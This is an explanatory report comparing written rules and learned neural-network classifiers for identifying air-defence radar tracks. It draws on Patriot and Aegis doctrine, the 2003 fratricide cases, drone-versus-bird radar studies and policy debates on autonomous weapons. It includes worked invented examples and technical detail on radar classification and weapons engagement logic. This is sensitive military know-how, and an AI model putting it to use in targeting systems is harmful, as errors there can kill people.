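# Rule-based and learned classification of air-defence targets when conditions change

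## How an air-defence system decides what a radar track is

Air-defence systems find aircraft and missiles by radar, work out which of them are threats, and fire interceptor missiles at those. The U.S. Army's land-based Patriot, in service since the early 1980s, and the U.S. Navy's shipborne Aegis do much of this in software, using rules that people wrote in advance. This older method is still the usual one. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* counts about 40 militaries that have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, often with "essentially deterministic, good old-fashioned AI". To build a newer kind of classifier, engineers fit a program, usually a neural network, to examples whose class they already know. Both kinds can fail when conditions differ from those their designers expected, and such failures can kill friendly crews. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq,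 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

### From echo to track

A radar sends out pulses and picks up their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the object's distance, the direction of the beam gives its bearing and elevation, and a shift in the echo's frequency gives how fast it is approaching. One echo is little evidence of a moving object, since hills and rain return echoes too. When several successive echoes fit the path of a single moving object, the software opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed, heading and history. All later steps use this track, which operators in a closed shelter see as a symbol on a screen.

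The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual for the early version of the system, describes how a battalion pools its tracks. Each of up to six batteries has its own radar and reports every stable track to a battalion control station, where a computer checks whether two batteries are following the same object. If an enemy jams the radar, a battery may get a direction but no distance, and the battalion then needs directions from at least three batteries to fix the position reliably. Aegis similarly combines data from several sensors into one track file, according to NAVSEA, the U.S. Navy's ship-systems command. The Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* puts the capacity of the system's main radar at more than 100 targets at once.

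Some tracks do not correspond to real objects. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper, notes that turbulent air and coastal clutter can make a radar register contacts that do not exist or miss real ones. Later steps may not catch a false track, because a classifier can still assign it a class.

### What it is, and whose it is

The system must then classify and identify each track. Classification determines what kind of object it is, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes on radar emissions and so threatens the battery). Identification determines whether it is friend, hostile or unknown. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, phrases the two questions in *Patriot Wars* as "What is it? Whose is it?" The chapter *Patriot Air Defense System*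 in the Army's field manual FM 44-100-2 also lists target classification and target identification as separate functions of the radar.

An aircraft's type must be judged separately from whether it is hostile, since an F-16 may belong to either side and its type alone doesn't justify shooting. With missiles, the type nearly settles whether the target is hostile, because a friendly anti-radiation missile would have no reason to dive at the battery. A jet mislabelled as an anti-radiation missile is therefore in effect classed as hostile without anyone deciding whose jet it is.

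The main evidence for identification is IFF, short for identification friend or foe. The battery sends a coded radio challenge, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer it. Its modes include Mode 1, which is unencrypted, and Mode 4, which is encrypted and therefore hard to fake. A valid Mode 4 reply is close to proof that an aircraft is friendly, but an aircraft that sends no reply may be an enemy, a neutral, or a friend whose transponder has failed. The tones described in *FM 44-46*, the manual for the Army's shoulder-fired Stinger missile, reflect this. They tell the gunner "positive friend", "possible friend" or "unknown", but never "hostile", and no tone at all means a malfunction.

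In practice, the questions of what a track is and whose it is overlap. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the inquiry into the Tornado's loss, describes Patriot as recognising hostile missiles by flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Patriot therefore used a missing reply, which is weak evidence of whose a track is, to help classify the track as a missile.

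### Rules in Patriot and Aegis

According to the 1987 manual, Patriot's software in automatic identification mode compares each track with a list of criteria every few seconds and adds or subtracts points. A track gains points for flying inside a safe-passage corridor, the lane assigned to returning friendly aircraft, and for keeping to the agreed speed. It loses points for entering a prohibited volume of airspace and, if commanders authorise these criteria, for jamming or appearing suddenly at low level. Enough positive points make the track an "assumed friend" or "friend", enough negative points make it "hostile", and anything between stays "unknown". A valid Mode 4 reply makes the track a "true friend" regardless of its score or any label an operator had given it, though the operator can revoke the new label afterwards.

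The U.S. Army preferred this mode to manual identification because it was faster and more consistent. Crews could not change the point values, but they could choose among three sets, for peacetime, heightened alert and war. The values are in a secret companion manual. Patriot's thresholds for these points and for the flight profiles used to identify a missile are not public either, so outside accounts can describe the form of its rules but not the numbers.

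Aegis crews write more of the rules themselves. These "doctrine statements" are if-then rules that, according to Montgomery, can refer to geometry (range, bearing, altitude), kinematics (course, speed, closest point of approach), identity, IFF response and category (air, surface or subsurface). For example, a statement might classify an air track as a threat if it is inside a given range, is closing above a given speed and gives no IFF reply. Before a deployment, the crew writes these statements based on what it knows about the weapons in the region.

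### Who must act for a missile to fly

Before launching at a track labelled hostile, Patriot checks the weapons control status of the airspace. Under "weapons free" the system may automatically engage both hostile and unknown tracks, under "weapons tight" only hostile ones, and under "weapons hold" none. It then estimates whether the track threatens something the battery defends, and how long the crew has left to launch. This "time to last launch" is the time the target needs to reach the defended asset minus the time the interceptor needs to fly out. If the target needs 90 seconds and the interceptor needs 30, the crew has 60 seconds to launch. The system puts the most urgent tracks at the top of a queue.

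The engagement mode, which is set separately from the identification mode, determines how the system handles that queue. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must order each engagement, so an inattentive crew will miss a target. In automatic mode, the system works through the queue unless an operator stops it, so the same inattention results in a launch. Aegis can also fire without a human order, but the Navy deliberately interrupts the process before engagement, including with a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch that disables the launchers.

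Crews use automatic mode because of ballistic missiles. A jet closing at 250 metres per second takes four minutes to cover 60 kilometres, but a ballistic missile at 1,500 metres per second takes 40 seconds, and the crew must fit detection, judgement and the interceptor's flight into that time. Hawley considers the process too complex and too short for people to take a direct part in it, and Sanders (2009), in *Rules of engagement policies automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, similarly holds that responses must be "near automatic" to work. When the Army first fielded Patriot, mainly against aircraft, the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles.

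### Four tracks, two classifiers

An invented example shows how a written rule and a learned classifier can disagree about the same tracks. None of its numbers comes from a real system.

A battery wants to recognise anti-radiation missiles. Its written rule has three conditions: closing speed above 250 metres per second, descent angle above 10 degrees, and no IFF reply. A track that meets all three is a missile. The alternative is a small learned classifier using the same three measurements. Engineers collect past tracks of known class, friendly jets flying at 150 to 300 metres per second and missiles at 600 to 900, and let a fitting procedure choose the weights that best separate them. Suppose it arrives at

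z = 0.01 × speed + 0.1 × angle + 2 × silence − 9,

where silence is 1 if there was no IFF reply and 0 if there was. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns z into a score between 0 and 100%, and a score above 50% means "missile".

| Track | Closing speed | Descent angle | IFF reply | Written rule | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: anti-radiation missile | 800 m/s | 30° | none | missile | 98% |
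| B: friendly jet | 240 m/s | 2° | valid | not a missile | 0.2% |
| C: friendly jet, failed transponder | 280 m/s | 12° | none | missile | 5% |
| D: radar-homing drone | 60 m/s | 5° | none | not a missile | 0.3% |

The written rule and the learned classifier both identify tracks A and B correctly. On track C the classifier is right and the rule is wrong, by a small margin in both speed and angle. They disagree because the rule uses a fixed speed threshold, while the classifier's threshold depends on the angle of descent. The rule counts a silent track as a missile if it is faster than 250 metres per second and descending more steeply than 10 degrees. The classifier's speed threshold falls by 10 metres per second for each extra degree of descent, from 580 metres per second at 12 degrees to 400 at 30 degrees.

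Anyone who had looked at the same past tracks could have set the rule's speed limit at 400 metres per second and classified track C correctly, so this result doesn't show that learning is better in itself. The rule also handles the IFF reply better, because it treats a valid reply as a veto. In the learned classifier, a valid reply only counts as much as a 200 metres per second difference in speed, so a track that replies correctly while diving at 30 degrees and 700 metres per second still scores 73%.

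Track D, a slow drone that homes on radars, lies outside the fitted data, which include no track below 150 metres per second. The rule does not flag it because it fails the speed condition. The learned classifier scores it at 0.3% as an anti-radiation missile, but this low score does not indicate confidence, since it reflects only how far the track lies from a line drawn between jets and fast missiles. The line extends indefinitely, and scores grow more extreme as the measurements do. A ballistic missile falling silently at 60 degrees and 1,500 metres per second would score above 99.9999% as an anti-radiation missile, although the fitted data include no ballistic missiles.

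### When the field differs from the data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a classifier and the data it receives in use. If x is a track's measurements and y is its true class, the joint distribution of x and y differs between the two sets of data. Three kinds of difference matter most here.

When inputs change, the classes stay the same but their members produce different measurements. Suppose friendly jets begin to dive home fast to avoid ground fire. If one with a failed transponder closes at 520 metres per second and descends at 20 degrees, the written rule classifies it as a missile, even with the rule's speed threshold raised to 400 metres per second, and the learned classifier gives it a 55% probability of being one. Statistics textbooks often treat a milder case, covariate shift, in which the mix of measurements x changes but the probability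 of each class given x does not. The diving jets break that condition because they produce measurements that used to come only from missiles.

When class proportions change, each class looks the same as before but becomes more or less common. In the first 30 days of the 2003 war, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties, according to Defense Science Board figures cited by Montgomery. A missile score fitted to equal numbers of missiles and jets is far too high under those conditions. The written rule doesn't account for proportions, so its false alarms increase with the traffic.

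New classes are kinds of object that nobody provided for, like the drone. How a system treats them depends on its default. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes weapons that compare a possible target with a library of approved targets and do not attack if it is missing. This default protects anything not in the library, but in a battery under attack it would let the drone through. Patriot can instead label the object "unknown", which leaves the decision to the crew unless the airspace is "weapons free".

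Written rules are vulnerable to all of this too, because the people who write them also assume certain conditions. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement algorithms "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. The Tornado met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were broad enough to cover the many such missiles available worldwide. The Ministry of Defence reports the inquiry's view that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. If Iraq had owned a missile that nobody knew about, however, tighter criteria might have missed it. Patriot's purpose had also changed, since Hawley (2007) recalls in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the Army intended it for use against aircraft but used it mainly against ballistic missiles after 1991.

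Patriot and Aegis both allow for some changes in conditions, but someone has to notice the change and adjust the system by hand. Patriot has three sets of points because the same behaviour means different things in peace and in war, and Aegis crews should rewrite their doctrine statements when the ship moves to another region.

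## The case for explicit rules

People can adjust Patriot and Aegis by hand because the rules exist as text that someone can read and change. The case for explicit rules rests on this, and does not depend on rules making fewer mistakes than networks. Supporters argue that where a wrong classification can kill a friendly crew, people should be able to check the criteria before use, find the fault after an accident and know who was responsible for it. The Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes this argument most fully in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her paper is mainly about courts and hospitals, but other writers have made parts of the same argument about weapons.

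### From reading a rule to answering for it

The invented missile rule requires a closing speed above 250 metres per second, a descent angle above 10 degrees and no IFF reply. A reviewer can read it in a minute and see that it would classify a jet like track C as a missile.

The reviewer can also work out which tracks will trigger the rule, including tracks that no aircraft has yet flown. A jet that comes down from 6,000 metres over 30 kilometres of ground descends at about 11 degrees. If it closes at 280 metres per second and its transponder fails, the rule classifies it as a missile. Planners can therefore tell returning pilots to descend at less than 10 degrees near the battery. A jet that does so cannot trigger the rule at any speed, provided the radar measures the angle correctly. A 2026 paper from ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group) similarly describes the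 behaviour of Patriot and Aegis as "in principle, fully specifiable". The rule is also simple to test. For the most critical flight software, civil aviation guidelines call for tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tracks are enough to show this for the missile rule: one that meets all three conditions, and three that each fail a different one.

After an accident, investigators can use each condition in the rule to work out what would have changed the classification. Track C would not have been classified as a missile if it had flown 30 metres per second slower, descended 2 degrees less steeply or answered the challenge. Investigators can be certain of this because the rule has no other inputs. ARI concedes that older systems have caused tragic accidents but calls their logic "retrospectively legible".

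Engineers can then change the faulty line. Raising the speed limit to 400 metres per second relabels only silent, steep tracks between 250 and 400, so they know in advance that a real missile in that band will now get through. Retraining a network does not show them which kinds of track will be relabelled.

Finally, people are responsible for the figure of 250, because somebody chose it and somebody approved it. Rudin thinks black boxes weaken this kind of responsibility, because the companies that sell them profit without suffering from individual bad predictions, and so have less reason to be careful. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes the failure modes of autonomous systems as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" (quoted in UNIDIR, 2021). *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) presents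 this as a paradox, since it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a particular failure that nobody could anticipate, although everyone knew that some failure would come. A written criterion reduces this problem, because its author could have worked out which tracks would meet it. Some of the problem remains, because Holland Michel's warning covers all autonomous systems, and false or missing sensor data can cause errors in a rule-based system too.

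### Rudin's argument for readable models

The small learned classifier in the earlier example has only three weights and a constant, so a reviewer could take every one of these steps with it too. The argument therefore counts against classifiers that nobody can read, whether or not they come from data. Rudin's own proposal is to learn models from data while forcing them to stay short. The fitting procedure minimises

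share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model,

where size might be the number of rules and λ is the price of each one. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule must cut the training error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. One such procedure, CORELS, produced a list of three if-then rules that predicts re-arrest from age, sex and past offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 inputs.

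Rudin rejects the usual alternative, which is to keep the complicated model and build a second one to explain it. If the second model matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the first. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong and the user cannot tell which. She also doubts that counterfactuals computed for a black box are enough, partly because there may be several, and which is easiest for a loan applicant to act on depends on circumstances the lender doesn't know. That objection matters less in an accident inquiry, where the investigator wants to know what caused the label.

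Rudin argues that a readable model can often match the accuracy of a more complex one, though many engineers assume otherwise. Her reason is that a finite set of data usually permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large enough collection of them will probably include a simple one. In her work on New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results led to larger gains, because the team found errors in the data. She limits the claim mostly to data with meaningful features. Speed, altitude and heading are such features, so the argument fits a track record fairly well, but it fits raw echoes or radar images less well. For photographs, she cites networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples and are roughly as accurate as ordinary networks, but she has no evidence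 from radar.

An enemy who learned of the 250 metres per second limit could build a slower missile, so the U.S. Army has a good reason to keep Patriot's point values secret. Rudin argues that gaming a good open model does no harm, since raising a credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy, but that argument fails for air defence. Rudin also counts secret models as black boxes. COMPAS is an example, since experts designed it by hand and its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it. Patriot's rules are a black box in the same sense to an allied pilot with no access to the secret manual.

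### What critics of trained weapons add

In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) argues that hand-coded systems can guarantee accurate and consistent output, but only within narrow domains. His evidence includes a 2024 test in which a hand-coded planning program solved every block-stacking problem, while OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the standard ones and 23.63% of those needing at least 20 steps. o1-preview is long out of date, and the program's perfect score depended on a complete description of how blocks behave. Nobody has such a description for jets and missiles in a war. A guarantee that software follows its rules is useful, but the rules may still be wrong for the aircraft and missiles it has to classify.

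Carchidi also notes that critics first made this complaint about rules. In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman criticised a US plan for military AI built largely on hand-coded knowledge, arguing that designers could not anticipate every circumstance the machines would meet. ARI now makes a similar criticism of neural networks, but adds that a network can be confidently wrong without giving any warning.

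Error rates are another argument for explicit rules. In a 2025 report on machine learning in safety-critical systems, the US National Academies compare the 97.0% accuracy of the best image classifier on a standard test with a common safety requirement of one error in a billion. They conclude that existing machine learning cannot close the gap alone. Patriot's rules also fell far short of that requirement. Two friendly aircraft were lost in some 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, and many of those sorties probably never came near a battery. The Academies conclude that engineers must design whole systems that are safer than their learned parts, which is different from requiring written rules.

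Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, takes a similar position, though supporters of rules often cite her. According to Carchidi's summary of her 2025 paper, she wants to keep generative AI (systems such as language models) out of all weapon control because it is inaccurate and inconsistent. A radar classifier that only assigns one of a few labels is not generative AI. Her *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* calls for "meaningful human certification" of autonomous weapons in place of meaningful human control. Her *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* adds that certifiers need physical test ranges because simulation alone could miss catastrophic faults. A learned classifier could in principle pass such tests.

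Armies copy rule-based software as well as learned models, and a bad threshold in that software puts every battery that uses it at risk. This weakens the contrast that *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic, draws between the 2003 failure of "a single battery's identification system" and a flawed model copied to every node in a network.

### Determinism, readability and predictability

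Most neural-network classifiers are deterministic, contrary to ARI's description of neural networks as "not deterministic algorithms". A program is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output, and a network does the same arithmetic every time once engineers fix its weights after training. A panel of NASA and industry specialists, reported by Aerospace America, listed "All AI is non-deterministic" among the myths about certification. Outputs do vary when a language model picks words partly at random or when a system keeps learning in the field, and small rounding differences between processors can change the result in borderline cases.

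Determinism matters less than it seems to, since a battery never receives exactly the same measurements twice. Supporters of rules mostly care about two other properties. A classifier is readable if a person can follow how its inputs lead to its output, and predictable if a person can say in advance how it will behave in the conditions it will meet. Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes the two in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, saying that an AI system should do what people expect and do it for reasons people can understand.

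Even a readable, deterministic rule can be unpredictable. Reid (2016), in *Unpredictable Outcome in Unstructured Environments*, a set of Australian defence science slides, mentions deterministic systems that are "strongly unpredictable". A simple example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops anything before the decimal point, and repeats. After nine steps, 0.300 becomes 0.600 but 0.301 becomes 0.112, so an error of 0.001 in the starting value makes the forecast badly wrong.

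A single classification does not amplify errors like this, but its predictability still depends on the traffic. Someone who has read the missile rule can say how it will classify any given track, yet may not know how many friendly jets will descend steeply towards base next week without answering identification queries. The Tornado's crew died even though Patriot's criteria were explicit. Testers may be able to predict a network's behaviour quite well in conditions they have sampled densely, even if they cannot interpret the network itself, and designers can guarantee some properties, such as that a higher speed never lowers the missile score.

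### When the rules multiply

The missile rule is easy to read because it has three conditions, but a rule with twenty yes-or-no conditions has 1,048,576 possible combinations. Testers may need only 21 cases to show that each condition in a single decision can affect the result by itself, which leaves nearly all the combinations untested. Rudin acknowledges the problem in computer-built rule sets, where older methods might use 200 conditions when 5 would be as accurate. Spazian and colleagues note that experts regard inspectable code as a robust safeguard, but that it is unclear how far it prevents hidden interactions in highly autonomous systems. They add that such interactions may be more likely in systems that rely on machine learning.

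Patriot's second fatal error in 2003 involved an interaction between settings that were each simple to describe alone. According to ARI, the Army had begun keeping launchers on standby so that a person would have to act before a launch. An officer then ordered the launchers to ready as a preparation, and the change automatically started an engagement.

Rudin argues that a rule set of the form "A and B, or C and D, or E and F" can contain hundreds of such pairs and still give a short reason for each verdict, because one true pair is enough. This helps an investigator who asks why the system called a jet a missile. It is less helpful for finding out what would have changed the verdict, since the jet may have met two pairs and would have kept its label if only one had failed. A reviewer who wants to know beforehand which jets are at risk must still read the whole list, which can become impractical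 as the rule set grows, even if each explanation stays short.

### What official texts require

The US Defense Department's AI principles, released in February 2020, include "traceability". Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes this principle, which requires relevant personnel to "possess an appropriate understanding of the technology" and extends to transparent and auditable data methods. A demand to audit data makes most sense for systems that learn from data, so the principle presupposes learned systems and cannot be a requirement to use written rules.

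Directive 3000.09 is the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version, which ARI treated as current in April 2026, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by" an operator. This definition depends on the operator's role, whatever kind of software the weapon uses. The directive also requires testing to show that weapons function as anticipated in realistic conditions, and designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. A neural network could meet these requirements. ARI wants Congress to also make vendors demonstrate explainability before they win a contract, but even that would not oblige them to write explicit rules.

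The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons is still drafting its text, and its members have agreed that no part has consensus until every part does. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a weapon as a combination of components that can "identify, select, and engage a target", wording that could again cover both rules and networks. The draft's fifth part, discussed in Geneva in March 2026, comes closer to the argument for rules. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a campaign group's statement to the meeting, the draft says that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The statement also welcomes a paragraph on measures to improve users' "functional understanding" of systems, a term that suggests knowing what a weapon will do more than reading its code.

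None of this is binding yet. A conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes this to US and Russian opposition. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries will continue talks until 2028.

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues criticise existing treaties and principles for not separating conventional autonomous weapons from those that use modern AI, whose black-box decisions can obscure who is accountable. A rule about predictability alone would also be hard to apply. Spazian and colleagues point out that predictability has no universal scale, because it depends on the user and the surroundings as well as on the weapon.

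## The case for learned classifiers

A rule can be checked only after someone has written it, and supporters of learned classifiers argue that for many targets nobody can write one. Rules about speed and altitude are easy to write but often fail to separate the classes, and the details of the radar echo that do separate them are too numerous to handle by hand. Supporters also argue from Patriot's record that written rules are not a safe default. Most of the public evidence concerns radars that tell small drones from birds, because armed forces keep most of their recordings of jets and missiles secret.

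### Where speed and altitude stop helping

A subsonic cruise missile flies at about 240 metres per second, and a jet returning from a strike may fly at the same speed. Small drones and birds have even more in common. Miske's (2023) US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Countering Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems with Advanced Data Analysis and Machine Learning*, attributes the difficulty of telling them apart by radar to their similar size, slow movement and low altitude.

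Suppose, as an invented example, that birds fly at 8 to 18 metres per second and drones at 5 to 20, with all speeds in each range equally common. A rule that classifies everything faster than 18 metres per second as a drone never flags a bird, but it catches only 13% of the drones. Lowering the threshold to 13 catches 47% of the drones but also flags half the birds. No speed threshold separates the two well, and adding an altitude threshold helps little if both stay below 150 metres.

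Crews cannot sort these tracks by eye either. *A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar* (Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports that Gamekeeper, a drone-surveillance radar from the defence company Thales, averaged between 6,500 and 11,200 new tracks an hour at six sites in Britain and France. Almost none of these tracks were drones.

A track record holds about six numbers per update, but the radar echo it is derived from contains far more information. Two ways of analysing the echo matter most for classification.

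### Echo strength along the target's length

A high-resolution range profile shows how strongly each part of a target reflects, from its nearest point to its farthest. The radar sends a pulse that sweeps across a band of frequencies. Processing then squeezes the long echo into short spikes, one for each reflecting part, and sorts them by delay. The smallest distance the radar can separate is

range resolution = speed of light / (2 × bandwidth),

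so a bandwidth of 300 megahertz gives cells of half a metre. A Tornado is nearly 17 metres long and would fill about 33 cells if it flew straight at the radar, with peaks where the nose, air intakes and tail reflect strongly. A 4-metre anti-radiation missile would fill 8. Speed and descent angle cannot supply this kind of evidence.

The profile changes with the angle of view. If the Tornado's nose points 60 degrees away from the radar, its fuselage covers only 8.5 metres of range and the profile's peaks shift and merge. *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (2026) argues that classifiers must take this angle into account. Jamming also corrupts the profile, because its energy lands in the same cells as the target's. According to *JointHRRP-Net* (2026), which proposes a network for use under jamming, most existing methods still assume a clean or only slightly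 corrupted profile.

### Frequency shifts from moving parts

A target's approach shifts the frequency of its echo by 2 × speed / wavelength. For a radar with a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a drone closing at 10 metres per second produces a shift of 667 hertz. Its rotors add further shifts, known as micro-Doppler. The tip of a 12-centimetre blade turning 80 times a second moves at about 60 metres per second, alternately towards the radar and away from it. This spreads a faint echo up to 4,000 hertz on either side of the main one. Because a two-bladed rotor looks the same every half turn, the faint echo forms lines 160 hertz apart.

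Birds produce a different pattern from drones. *How Does Micro-Doppler Radar Classify Drones?* (2026), a page by the Dutch radar maker Robin Radar, gives typical rates of 50 to 100 turns a second for drone rotors and 4 to 10 beats a second for bird wings. To make the pattern visible, software cuts the signal into short slices, computes the strength of each frequency in each slice, and sets the results side by side. The resulting picture, a spectrogram, can hold more than 80,000 values for a few seconds of flight.

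Engineers can write a rule to find the evenly spaced lines in a rotor's echo, and older methods do search for them. The rule works while the lines are clear, but Ahmad and colleagues put the rotor echo 15 to 20 decibels below the echo from the drone's body, or between a thirtieth and a hundredth of its power. The rotor echo also fades quickly with distance, blade guards can hide it, and roof fans and air-conditioning units produce similar lines. Supporters of learning expect a network to do better because it can combine many weak traces that would each fall below a rule's threshold. In *AirGuard*, Luo, Chu and colleagues (2026) give a network both the range profile and the micro-Doppler picture, though they trained and tested it on 237,600 simulated images.

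### Fitting a network to labelled echoes

Engineers first need recordings whose class they know. They can get these by flying their own drones past the radar or by pointing a camera at other tracked objects to identify them. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, then slides small grids of weights across the spectrogram. Each grid gives a high value wherever the image matches its pattern, such as a pair of parallel lines. Later layers combine these values, and the last layer turns them into a score p between 0 and 1 for "drone".

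Training needs a measure of how wrong the scores are. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for one recording is

loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for a drone and 0 for a bird. A drone scored at 0.9 costs 0.11, while a drone scored at 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes dominate the average.

The smallest case has one measurement x, the strength of the rotor lines, and a score computed from z = w × x + b with the same formula as in the earlier missile example. Take one drone with x = 0.8 and one bird with x = 0.2, and start with w and b at zero. Both recordings score 50%, and the average loss is 0.69. The slope of the loss with respect to w is the average of (p − y) × x, here (−0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = −0.15, so raising w reduces the loss. The slope for b is zero. Raising w by ten times the size of its slope, to 1.5, moves the drone to 77% and the bird to 57%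 and cuts the average loss to 0.56. The bird still scores above 50%, so the procedure repeats the step, now adjusting b as well. With w at 10 and b at −5, the scores would be 95% and 5% and the loss 0.05. A real network does the same with thousands or millions of weights.

People still make choices that affect who gets hurt when a classifier is learned. Drones are usually rare in the training data, so a network can achieve a low loss by classifying almost everything as a bird. In *Radar UAV/Bird Trajectory Feature Classification Based on TCN-Transformer*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had about eleven birds for every drone. They multiplied the loss by 2.0 for drones and 0.6 for birds, and added 1,000 artificial drone tracks. Such weights set how heavily a missed drone is penalised in training relative to a false alarm. For a battery that must tell missiles from friendly jets, somebody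 would have to choose and defend equivalent weights, as somebody chose the 250 metres per second in the written rule.

### Measured comparisons

Tong and colleagues tested their network on real tracks from a Chinese military radar, using only the first five positions of each track, or about ten seconds of flight. *LSTM-Transformer Hybrid Network for UAV-Bird Classification Using Radar Track Information* (Jiang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used 1,122 real tracks from another radar. Both networks take sequences of positions, speeds and similar measurements as input, without micro-Doppler images. The other methods in the table, random forest and XGBoost, combine many small trees of if-then thresholds.

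| Test | Method | Drones found | Birds called drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues: 40 drones, 571 birds, 10 seconds | Network | 80% | 3.15% |
| Same | Random forest, same 15 measurements | 50% | 0.35% |
| Jiang and colleagues: 84 drone and 337 bird segments, 60 seconds | Network | 98.8% | 1.78% |
| Same | XGBoost, five hand-designed features | 63.8% | 4.72% |
| Same source, 10 seconds | Network | 56.0% | 2.67% |

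Jiang and colleagues' result is stronger evidence for networks, because over 60 seconds their network missed fewer drones and raised fewer false alarms than XGBoost. But XGBoost received only summaries, such as average speed and variation in heading, so some of the gain may come from the network's richer input. The network also needed time, finding little more than half the drones after ten seconds. A battery facing a ballistic missile may have less than a minute for its entire response.

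The test by Tong and colleagues is harder to score. Their network found 32 of the 40 drones and mislabelled 18 birds, while the random forest found 20 drones and mislabelled 2 birds. If the birds were friendly jets, many people would prefer the random forest. A fair comparison would set both methods to the same false-alarm rate and then count the drones found, as *EchoHawk* (2026) does for a system that detects drones by sound. The network's 80% detection rate also comes from only 40 drones, and could easily be between 65% and 90% in a larger sample.

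Neither study tested thresholds set by a person, although Tong and colleagues say that simple speed or echo-strength thresholds lead to missed drones and false alarms. An older experiment, *Bird and micro-drone spectral width and classification* (White, Jahangir and colleagues, 2023), came closer by fitting a single cut-off to the frequency spread of each echo, which is usually wider for birds. It used a radar overlooking Birmingham and two quadcopters with rotors too small to leave a clear micro-Doppler trace. The cut-off was right about 83% of the time when the radar detected one target at a time, but some versions were little better than guessing when several targets shared a radar cell. A network that received whole spectrograms from the mixed set was right 89% of the time on 957 test images. The researchers had picked out the bird tracks by eye and kept only unambiguous ones, which probably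 made the test easier than real surveillance.

*Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026) holds the false-alarm rate fixed, but for detecting targets, the step before classifying them. It compares a neural network with a conventional threshold that rises and falls with the local noise, with a target for both of at most one false alarm in a thousand. On generated data, the network did worse than the threshold after basic training. It clearly outperformed the threshold once its designers added empty profiles and other difficult cases to the training set, but it remained weak on faint echoes.

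### What fielded systems are known to use

Learned classifiers are already in service against drones. Robin Radar says its IRIS radar combines micro-Doppler with deep neural networks, and that customers have deployed more than 500 of the radars, including at military airbases and in battlefield operations. It says the radar can classify a 3-kilogram drone at up to 2 kilometres. The company's page does not include the network's design, training data or error rates.

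The US maker Echodyne is less specific. In a statement on a US government trade site, Echodyne (2024) says its EchoGuard radar uses the Doppler signature to give each nearby track a probability of being a drone, but does not name the algorithm. A company brochure mentions machine learning only in general terms. Echodyne (2025) also reports that its larger EchoShield radars fed the US Army's short-range air-defence picture in an exercise and supplied coordinates for weapons. This is evidence that the Army used the radars' position data, but not that it relied on their labels. Thales also advertises classification for Gamekeeper, but a radar can classify without a learned model.

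None of these companies says its classifier decides whether to fire at a crewed aircraft. Public accounts of Patriot and Aegis describe written rules, and the classification software in current versions is secret. The nearest public evidence is therefore experience with drones and birds, where a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary camera check.

### Patriot's rules as a baseline

Opponents of written rules can cite Hawley's account of Patriot against supporters, who often treat the rules as the safe option that a network must beat. From the late 1970s until the Army fielded the system in 1984, Hawley worked on studies which suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because the engagement algorithms were too "brittle" for unusual or ambiguous situations. In his view, such algorithms work in black and white, and operators must handle the grey cases, if they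 have the time and skill.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that those algorithms came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, in cluttered airspace with a much greater chance of mistaking one kind of track for another. The Army had in effect moved a set of rules out of the conditions they were designed for. This is the failure that critics expect of networks, and it happened even though the rules were explicit.

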